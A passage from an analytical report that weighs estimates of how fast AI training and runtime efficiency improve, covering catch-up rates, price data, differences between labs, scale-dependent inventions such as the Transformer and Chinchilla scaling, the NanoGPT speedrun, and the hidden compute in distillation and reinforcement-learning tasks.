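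The rate varies greatly from line to line. It is 8.6× at 20 points, 210× at 25, 30,000× at 45 and 2.1× at 50. Each line runs through only a few models, between three and eight up to 45 points and two above that, where Scher set the weights to zero. Dropping the line at 45 points and keeping Scher's other weights lowers the average from 57× to 25×.

One critic argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, inflated the estimate. Their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient software, the critic said, so the next company to match them would seem to have made a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives this argument some support. It reached the same band as Grok 3 about a week later, with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, and Scher agrees that a week of invention can't explain the difference. But when Scher reran the analysis without either model, the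 average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim.

The critic still thought the estimate was too high, partly because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, replace some training compute with compute during use. But their forecasts were similar. Scher predicted that by September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model, with a twentieth of its training compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth, but warned that this measure overstates real progress. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

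The estimate also depends on which developers the researcher includes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tracked the smallest amount of compute that had achieved 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Over the period their data covers, which ends in March 2025, that amount fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

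Software contributed much less to progress in the best models. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top scorers in the first and last parts of the data. In the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted, this growth was enough to explain the whole increase in scores. They left out reasoning models, which were one of the main software advances of the period. Even so, their result is a reason not to use a catch-up rate like Scher's in a scenario about the frontier.

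### Prices instead of training compute

Companies often keep training compute secret, but they have to publish prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and three colleagues used these prices to estimate runtime efficiency. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token to get the cost of running the whole benchmark. The token count matters because a reasoning model may have a lower price per token but use many more tokens.

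Their largest sample had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fitted:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds(score) + β₂ × t

The coefficient β₂ measures how quickly the price of a given score changes. Prices fell 5× to 10× a year. The estimate of software progress, about 3× a year, is lower because it covers only openly available models, on which competition should keep margins thin, and excludes the yearly improvement in hardware prices, about 1.3×. For GPQA Diamond, Tadepalli estimates software progress at 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×.

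This interval is narrower than Scher's, but this estimate also depends on the benchmark's difficulty. Among models of all kinds, and before any adjustment, the price of a score fell 31× a year in the top band and 1.7× in the bottom band. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, the result covers only 19 models and is consistent with no progress.

Because the 3× concerns runtime efficiency, it is weak support for the similar training rate in the 2024 study.

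### Missing compute figures and training for the test

Researchers who analyze training compute depend on estimates, because the leading companies seldom disclose it. Mertens and colleagues could find figures for large proprietary models only on LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own guesses. They repeated their analysis without those models, and the main pattern held.

Errors in compute estimates distort the trend more when a researcher tracks the model that used the least compute to reach a given capability. Underestimating a model's compute makes it look exceptionally efficient, so it becomes part of the trend, while overestimating it usually makes the model drop out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models.

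Missing models can also distort the result. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, but Scher had no reliable compute figure for o1 and left it out. If o1 took less compute than Grok 3, the true line at that level is less steep.

Compute figures also tend to cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies now put much more effort than before into post-training, which includes teaching models to reason. Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend, so none of the main estimates properly measures software progress in post-training.

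Capability scores can also mislead, because developers train for the tests. If a model improves on benchmarks but not much elsewhere, a researcher who relies on the scores will overestimate software progress. Mertens and colleagues may have found a sign of this. They estimated that the software gain shared by all developers was 7.5× on MMLU-Pro but 11× on a benchmark of competition mathematics, which suggests that some developers had worked on mathematics in particular.

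To test for the effect directly, Ho and colleagues estimated every model's capability separately on benchmarks that AI companies quote in their announcements and on benchmarks that no company quotes. Estimated capability was 0.12 higher on the quoted set, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With their average k of 0.168, this difference is equivalent to about twice the training compute. A one-off error of that size would badly distort a comparison over one year but matter much less over five. The test is fairly crude, though, since a company can train for a benchmark without quoting it.

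### Differences between laboratories

The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* includes the date but not the developer, so it treats all software from a given moment as equally good, whether it belongs to a leading company or a university group. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* how this could bias the result.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that only the amount of training data matters. The equation then becomes:

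ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × t

The estimated rate of software progress is β_year/β. If laboratories make up for poor software with more data, the models trained on the most data will tend to have worse software, so data will look less useful than it is. The fitted β will then be too small and the estimated rate too high. If instead the laboratories with the most data also have the best software, some of the effect of better software will be attributed to data, and the estimated rate will be too low.

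Whitfill thinks the correlation between data size and software quality could be positive or negative. A company with a big data operation probably also has skilled engineers, but a company with much better software may not need the largest data set to stay ahead. Whitfill ran simulations with a true growth rate of 45% a year, using the real dates and data sizes from the 2024 study. The method's estimate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5.

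Controlled experiments suggest that the 2024 study overestimates the rate of software progress. Researchers who kept the software the same throughout measured β at about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the study. If the experiments are right, the study's rate of progress is around nine times too high.

That factor of nine applies to the growth rate, so g + h falls from 0.99 to 0.11, and software progress slows from 2.7× a year to 1.12×. The time to halve the compute requirement rises from 8.4 months to more than six years. At that speed, software would hardly matter in a scenario. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, whose own study is the target, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

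Mertens and colleagues have since measured how much laboratories differ by fitting a similar equation to 809 models, with a separate term for each major developer. They estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The assumption of equal quality is therefore badly wrong. Developers of larger models also tended to be less efficient, which would make the 2024 study's rate too high, but this result was not statistically significant.

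Allowing for differences between developers does not produce a dependable rate either. The shared gain from models released around early 2023 to those released around late 2024 is 7.5×, or roughly 3.5× a year. But the coefficients for the period in between imply that the gain had already reached about 7.8×. Taken literally, this means all the shared progress happened in the first half of the data and none in the second, which very few people who follow AI would believe.

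A rate as low as 1.12× is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, the older version of the same exam. From this and the results of other GPT models, Ho estimates a rate of 2× to 5× a year. Whitfill's objection is probably best read as a reason to distrust the narrow interval around the 2024 estimate. Whitfill suggests relying more on experiments, in which researchers can vary software and compute separately.

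### A best guess of 10× a year

Ho reviewed the evidence in the article for Epoch AI and settled on 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The figure is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. The estimates behind it look like this:

| Source | Method | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Scaling law with a time term | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
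| Ho and colleagues | Capability scale, with k from Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Cheapest model at a fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at a fixed score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |

The ranges are of different kinds. The first is a 95% interval, the next two show how much the result varied between model families and capability bands, and the last is Scher's 80% interval around an overall estimate of 20×.

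Ho argues that the general picture can be trusted because different approaches all find that software improves several-fold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, who has inside knowledge as the head of Anthropic, gave a similar figure in 2025, when he guessed about 4× a year. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the newer studies all take their compute figures from Epoch AI and include many of the same models. Any systematic error in those figures would affect all of these studies.

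An estimate of several times a year seems well supported. The evidence for 10× in particular is much weaker, and Ho acknowledges that the number could change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". Most of the higher estimates measure catch-up progress, and some of what they count as software progress comes from data or the output of larger models.

Tadepalli weighs the same literature differently, pooling four estimates with half the weight on *The Price of Progress*, and arrives at about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli was estimating runtime efficiency, so the two figures need not match. But someone looking for "the rate of software progress" could use either figure, and the gap between the resulting projections grows by a factor of four with each year of a scenario.

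### Three years of compounding

Suppose a scenario runs for three years and software improves at a steady rate throughout. Ho's best guess and the two ends of the interval give very different worlds:

| Software progress per year | Software gain after three years | Orders of magnitude | Effective compute if training compute grows 5× a year | Time to a 1,000-fold software gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
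| 2× | 8× | 0.9 | 1,000× | 10 years |
| 10× | 1,000× | 3.0 | 125,000× | 3 years |
| 50× | 125,000× | 5.1 | about 16 million× | 1.8 years |

The gap between top and bottom is a factor of about 15,600, against 3.4 for physical compute over the same period.

Ho's interval mostly reflects uncertainty about the underlying rate of progress rather than variation between years, so forecasting errors compound instead of canceling out. If the true rate is 2× per year, a forecaster who assumes 10× will be too high by a factor of five after one year and a factor of 25 after two.

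The choice of rate affects dates just as much. If a scenario starts in January 2027 and needs a 1,000-fold software gain, the event it describes arrives in late 2028, at the start of 2030 or around the end of 2036, depending on the rate. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to deliver five orders of magnitude of progress. Ordinary progress would deliver the same gain in three years at the highest rate and in nearly 17 years at the lowest.

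Forecasters who model AI progress face the same difficulty. In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI research could become self-accelerating, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs.

Governments face it too, if they want to regulate AI by the amount of compute used in training. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year for how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Catch-up progress is the right measure here, because the worry is that a small group could copy what a large company has already done. The compute needed to build a dangerous model falls tenfold in about two years at the slowest rate in that range, and in less than seven months at the fastest. At the fastest rate,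 a regulator that reviewed its threshold once a year would always be behind.

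## What remains of the gains when training compute is held fixed

If software efficiency grew 10× a year, it would have risen about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Anson Ho, who proposed that rate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. Better training data may explain part of the gain. Another part may come from the growth in compute, because some software improvements save more compute when a developer trains a larger model.

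Historical rates of software progress come from years when training compute grew several-fold annually. A scenario with constant hardware requires the rate at which software improves when training compute stays the same. *Takeoff Forecast* is one such scenario, since it rules out larger training runs.

### Two scaling curves with different slopes

Each training method gives a roughly straight, downward-sloping line on a log-log graph of loss against training compute. Some new methods shift the line left without changing its slope, which saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Others make the line steeper, so the saving grows with compute.

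Suppose that moving from one level of loss to the next takes 10,000 times as much compute with an old method but only 1,000 times as much with a new one:

| Loss | Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10^16 | 10^15 | 10× |
| Medium | 10^20 | 10^18 | 100× |
| Low | 10^24 | 10^21 | 1,000× |

Nobody invents anything between the top row and the bottom row, but a researcher who compared each new model with the old method would record a 100-fold software gain. If developers increased their compute 10× a year, the gain would take six years and look like steady progress of about 2.2× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar example, in which developers change architecture once, in 2018, and still get credit for software progress in 2025.

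The same thing can be written as a formula. Leave out the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and suppose the rest is a/C^α with the old method and b/C^β with the new one. A developer using the new method with compute C then has a gain of:

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

The gain is constant only if α and β are equal. In the table β/α is 4/3, so the gain grows with the cube root of compute.

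This complicates the formula for effective compute, C × A, because A depends on C. In the example, if a developer's compute grows 5× a year, A grows 1.7× a year without any new ideas, and that growth stops if compute stops growing.

An auditor can apply this to the earlier example, in which a scenario writer cut compute growth from 5× to 2.5× a year and raised software growth to keep the same total. If software gains depend on scale, slower compute growth should also slow software growth, here from 1.7× to about 1.4× a year. The writer would have to explain why software growth rose instead.

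### Taking a modern language model apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold software gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated. They began with ablations, which measure how much one part of a system contributes by removing or replacing it. They swapped individual components of a small modern Transformer for older equivalents and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

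Most components gave a gain of less than 1.5×. A few gave around 2×, including Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and none gave as much as 4×.

The gains measured for separate changes also did not multiply when the changes were combined. The researchers reversed four changes at once to get something like the 2017 Transformer. Multiplying the separate effects predicted that this older model would need 3.43 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The researchers suggest that components work best with others from the same period, so an old part does more damage in a modern model than it did in its original setting. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 1.33× figure comes from fitted scaling curves, and a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7×.

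Multiplying together the gains from a list of inventions can overstate the rate of software progress. By the fitted curves, the four changes that Gundlach's team reversed should have delivered 0.54 OOMs but delivered only 0.12. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, cites Dario Amodei's statement that leading AI companies often find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. A scenario writer who multiplied a year's worth of these together could overestimate the total gain.

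Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago had run a similar test on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5×. One of these was FlashAttention, which makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so the 3.5× is not directly comparable with the 1.33×.

The largest change that Gundlach and colleagues tested was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. At about 10^15 FLOP, a modern Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM. The researchers took estimates for other improvements from the literature:

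- 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token
- 3× for better data sets
- 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens

Multiplied together, these come to about 60×. That leaves a factor of more than 350 between the small-scale result and the 22,000× estimate.

### The Transformer's growing lead

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. The Transformer's advantage in compute efficiency grew from 6.28× at the smallest scale to 26× at a lower loss, which Epoch AI says corresponds to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Using Adam instead of an older optimizer had about the same effect at every scale, and the effect of changes to the Transformer since 2017 was also roughly constant across scales.

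They found one other change that depended on scale, which was how developers divide additional compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into the model. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 10 times each for the same increase in compute.

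Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute this correction saves, assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct. The two rules give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP, but the saving is 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and keeps growing with scale.

They then extended both trends along the historical path of compute in leading models:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Gain by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 725× | 846× |
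| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Total | about 6,930× | about 21,400× |

By 2025, the top two rows account for 91% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. The 2023 total is within a factor of about three of the 22,000× estimate. Gundlach and colleagues can therefore explain most of a decade of measured progress by two ideas and a large increase in compute.

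When training compute is held at 10^18 FLOP, the total gain is only 155×. Chinchilla's rule saves almost no compute at that scale, so dividing 155× by the 2.6× from the smaller changes leaves roughly 60× for the Transformer.

### 2012 or 2017

Accounts of these totals use different starting years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, dates both the 21,400× and the 155× to 2017–2025. Hans Gundlach, the paper's lead author, dates the 155× to 2012–2023. The choice of dates changes the annual rate considerably:

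| Total | Counted from 2012 | Counted from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 21,400×, with compute growing, to 2025 | 2.2× a year | 3.5× a year |
| 155×, at 10^18 FLOP | 1.58× a year (to 2023) | 1.9× a year (to 2025) |

Gundlach and colleagues calculate their annual rates from 2012. They report 2.23× a year for the 6,930× total, which is correct only if the gain took 11 years, from 2012 to 2023. They also describe their baseline as a generic LSTM available in 2012. They mention 2017 because the Transformer appeared that year, and they attribute most progress between 2017 and 2025 to the two scale-dependent changes.

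The 2012 baseline includes some later improvements, because the researchers took most of its settings from a 2017 study and trained it with a modern version of Adam. Their totals therefore leave out some of the progress that LSTM developers made between 2012 and 2017, so the rates counted from 2012 are probably a little low. Rates counted from 2017 are probably too high, because they start just before the largest jump in the record and leave out the quieter years before it.

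The fixed-compute total is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate only 20× progress at 10^18 FLOP, and compare this with a 32-fold hardware improvement over ten years. Over a decade, 20× is about 1.35× a year.

The choice of reference method can matter even more than the dates. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer. A scenario writer who used the 63% as a forecast would predict software progress even if developers had only bought more chips.

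### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The experiments were very small by current standards. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the Transformer runs less than about 10^18, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues trained everything on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip.

A small error in the slope produces a large error in the extrapolated lead over that distance. Between 6.28× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16, the Transformer's lead grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would reach roughly 14,000× at 10^23 FLOP, similar to the paper's 2025 total without mixture-of-experts. If the lead only doubled with each tenfold increase beyond the tested range, it would reach about 2,400×.

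Later researchers traced the mistake in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments, and the mistake wasted more compute as developers scaled up. The slope that Gundlach and colleagues measured could be wrong for similar reasons.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard setting, was alone enough to improve the loss of one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings might close more of the gap or change the slope. The team acknowledges this and says a thorough search at every size was beyond its budget.

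Josephson independently found that the largest gains needed a lot of compute, and put the benefit of the Transformer at 10× to 50× at large scale, which is lower than the 91× that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017 models. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute therefore seems fairly good, but the total of 21,400× is much less certain.

### Mixture-of-experts models

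Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated how much progress depends on scale. They treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2×, though they say its relationship to scale is uncertain and did not test it themselves.

Forethought cites two scaling studies with much larger estimates: a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 in the other. Both find that the gain increases with compute, but they differ on how quickly.

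Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers set up the comparison. A reader replying to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the research by MIT's FutureTech lab, pointed to January 2025 experiments on mixture-of-experts models. Using one-eighth of the experts for each token gave a 3× gain, and using one thirty-second gave 6×, but the models needed 3 and 6 times as many tokens per active parameter to get the full benefit. A researcher who trains dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same amount of data would miss much of the gain.

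If the gain from mixture-of-experts does depend on scale, a developer with constant compute would get very little of the progress in the paper. Dividing the 2.6× for smaller changes by the 2× from mixture-of-experts leaves 1.3×.

Some improvements may become less effective with scale. Forethought cites a study of data filtering in which removing low-quality text helped small training runs, but with enough compute, filtering nothing worked best. An auditor therefore can't assume that larger runs will gain at least as much as a small experiment did.

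### The NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers can also measure progress directly at a small scale. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, running since 2024, to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. In the main track, the model can use at most about 124 million parameters for each token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text. Each record includes the design, training curve and time, so anyone can see what changed.

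*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses these records to estimate how much less compute people now need to train such a model. With model size and data held constant, efficiency improved about 1.61× a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 28-fold in total. Changes to the model's architecture contributed the most. This breakdown is approximate, because Gundlach asked Claude to assign each record to a single category and then spot-checked the results.

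Nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Better use of the hardware contributed only about 1.1× over the contest, but the starting code was already highly optimised. For the years before that, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 (at least $43,000) with that of a replication in 2024 ($672). After allowing for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, the cost had still fallen by a factor of a little over 2. The figures are so rough that the true factor could be negligible or fairly large.

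Improvements of this kind also have a ceiling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that developers cannot use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit. Developers who start with a poor implementation can make it many times faster, but a gain that large cannot be repeated every year.

The speedrun rate is very close to the 1.58× a year at 10^18 FLOP, a match Gundlach calls suspicious. It is probably a coincidence, because the 1.58× includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, while everyone in the speedrun starts with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, when the periods overlap, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77×.

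Gundlach suggests several reasons for this difference. Contestants may be tuning their entries too closely to the benchmark, or some of their tricks may not work on larger models, as the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has warned. The paper probably also missed some inventions. So far the gains look only slightly larger at 124 million parameters than at 1.5 billion. None of the speedrun's techniques clearly becomes much more valuable with scale.

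The contest also measures catch-up progress, while a constant-hardware scenario depends on the frontier rate. The two rates are equal if an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. But contestants have little reason to look for a method that only helps in a run 1,000 times as large.

Gundlach does not expect results in the contest to keep improving indefinitely, but notes that progress has recently sped up. Training efficiency could rise by several more orders of magnitude before it levels off, especially if the rules allowed larger changes to the architecture.

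### Annual rates at constant compute

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at probably less than 10×, excluding the Transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's rule. This is a rough guess based mainly on the results of Gundlach and colleagues, with an allowance for techniques they left out. The author initially estimated 3× to 5×, then raised the figure to 10× after comments from readers.

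| Estimate | Period | Total | Per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10^18 FLOP, including the Transformer | 2012–2023 | 155× | 1.58× | 4.0× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, excluding the Transformer | 2019–2023 | 2.85× | 1.30× | 2.2× |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | about 28× | 1.61× | 4.2× |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2018–2026 | under 10× | under 1.33× | under 2.4× |

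Ho's best guess of 10× a year gives 1,000× over three years. A writer who uses that rate in a scenario with constant training compute assumes a gain at least 200 times as large as any in this table.

Some of that difference arises because these estimates mostly leave out better data and post-training, including the methods that teach models to reason. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with inventions that only help at scale. Better data is a more likely cause. The table is therefore evidence about algorithms for the main stage of training, and a constant-compute scenario could reasonably use a higher rate for software as a whole. But its writer would need to justify the increase with something other than the historical average.

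The table also describes past progress by human researchers. In *AI 2027*, a very large number of automated researchers do the work and might find improvements faster. The progress multiplier is supposed to represent this, so an auditor should check which rate it multiplies. A multiplier of 25 applied to 1.3× a year gives 25 years of progress in one year, or about 700×. Applied to 10× a year, it gives 10^25×.

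### Improvements that need a larger computer

Forethought argues that scale dependence could make future progress at constant compute either slower or faster than a forecaster would otherwise expect.

Past gains suggest that software progress would be slower if training compute were held fixed. Using a 2017 starting date, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the gains at that slower rate still come from the Transformer. A forecaster who expects past trends to continue, but without another invention of that size, should therefore expect even slower progress.

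The argument for faster progress is that the past may be a poor guide. Forethought imagines that new sets of improvements become available only when training runs reach certain sizes. Researchers in 2017, for example, could not have learned much about methods that only work at 10^27 FLOP. If companies scaled up to 10^32 FLOP and then held compute constant, automated researchers would have many more possible improvements to search through than anyone has today.

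One reader of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* thought its results made a fast takeoff driven only by software unlikely. Another replied that if two changes had produced 91% of the progress, nobody could know what would happen after a third. Two changes are too few to estimate how often such inventions occur, so this reply is a reason for wider uncertainty, but it does not show that a third invention is likely. Epoch AI suspects that methods with a huge benefit at constant compute are hard to find, because researchers would probably have found easy ones already, but it does not rule them out.

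Researchers also have to recognise scale-dependent improvements. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, but another method might look useless at that scale. Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress did not slow as the largest training runs became rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal such an improvement.

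Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, software would become 1,000 times as efficient in a little over six years, compared with 14 to 15 years at the speedrun's rate of 1.61× a year. If the slower rate applies under the limit, governments would have less need to police research.

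A plan that lets compute grow while holding back software, as *AI 2040: Plan A* does, would have the reverse problem. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. At today's scale, a good Transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a very badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so researchers would find the architecture hard to miss.

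## Data, distillation and reasoning: physical spending counted as software

Software can look more efficient because developers bought a bigger cluster or paid for something that the training compute figure omits. An analyst estimating a software gain usually counts only the compute in the final training run. The developer may also have used a larger model as a teacher, hired experts to write practice problems, or let the finished model think for longer about each answer. Each of these raises capability, and the analyst attributes the increase to software.

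### The teacher's compute

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" model. The teacher gives a probability for every token that could come next in a text, so the student gets more information from each example than in ordinary training, where a model learns only which token did come next.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, is a common example. According to Anson Ho's article for Epoch AI, it has 97% of BERT's capability for 3% of the compute, a gain of about 33×.

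The 97% is a ratio of test scores. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reported that DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, and BERT scored 79.5. ELMo, an older model, scored 68.7, or 86% of BERT's score, so 97% is less close than it sounds.

The 3% figure probably comes from confusing BERT with RoBERTa, a later relative that took more compute to train. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compare this only with the training of RoBERTa, which took 1,024 V100s for a day, so DistilBERT used 2.9% as many chip-hours. For BERT itself, Mercier (2021), in *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA*, estimated 0.95 petaflop/s-days (one is 10^15 operations a second for a day). The estimate for DistilBERT was 0.16, or 17% of BERT's.

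Neither percentage includes the compute that went into BERT, which had to exist before DistilBERT could learn from it. Clark and colleagues raised this objection to distilled models in *ELECTRA* (2020). Sanh and colleagues even built the student from every second layer of the teacher, and found that starting from random values instead cost 3.7 points on GLUE. The gain depends on how much of BERT's compute the analyst adds:

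| What the analyst counts | Petaflop/s-days per student | Gain over BERT |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, at 3% of BERT | 0.03 | 33× |
| DistilBERT, by Mercier's estimate | 0.16 | 5.9× |
| The same, plus a tenth of BERT (ten students) | 0.26 | 3.7× |
| The same, plus half of BERT (two students) | 0.64 | 1.5× |
| The same, plus all of BERT (one student) | 1.11 | 0.86× |

If the developers train only one student, they use 17% more compute than BERT needed and get a slightly worse model. This comparison still slightly favors DistilBERT, because training BERT to only 97% of its final score would have taken less than 0.95.

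Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, made the comparison under controlled conditions, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They write the full cost roughly as:

total compute = 3 × F_S × D_S + F_T × D_S + 3 × F_T × D_T

F is the compute needed to run one token through the student (S) or the teacher (T), and D is the number of tokens that each trains on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's data, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. The factor of 3 is there because training takes about three times as much compute per token as running a model.

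Suppose a student model with 1 billion parameters and a teacher with 10 billion each train on 200 billion tokens. Training the student takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, running the teacher about 4 × 10^21, and training the teacher about 12 × 10^21. An analyst who counts only the student's training misses 93% of the compute. Even if the teacher already existed, running it would take more than three times as much compute as training the student.

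Busbridge and colleagues found that when they counted the compute used to train the teacher, ordinary training always gave a better model of a given size for the same total compute. Distillation saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a threshold that rises with the size of the student. They measured loss on web text, so the result may not apply to students that learn from a teacher's worked solutions.

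Leading companies also sell access to their teacher models. In some cases, another company has paid to train the teacher. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A company with a small budget that trains on a rival's outputs gets some of the benefit of the rival's chips, and the saving shows up as its own software progress.

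Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is also the main reason models of a given quality get cheaper to run. On this view, distillation explains most of the 3× a year that *The Price of Progress* attributes to algorithms. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then reach a quality that used to require a bigger model. If Byrnes is right, the price decline depends on someone continuing to train better large models, so a scenario writer can't assume it would continue at the same rate if compute stopped growing.

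### Practice tasks and expert labour

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (usually automatic) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This requires environments, such as a copy of a shopping website or a spreadsheet program, and many tasks to attempt in them.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, which Epoch AI published in January 2026. The prices they heard were:

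- $200 to $2,000 for most tasks, and occasionally $20,000 for a complex software task
- about $300,000 for a good replica of a complicated product such as Slack
- four to five times the usual price if the seller supplies only one customer

Simple website copies are cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* gives a typical price of $20,000 each and reports that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. Three hundred would cost $6 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

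Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments. Barber and Denain point out that this was small compared with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research compute in 2026. But a company also needs compute to train on the tasks it buys. At the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Mechanize, a start-up in this field, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so these tasks would need another $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute.

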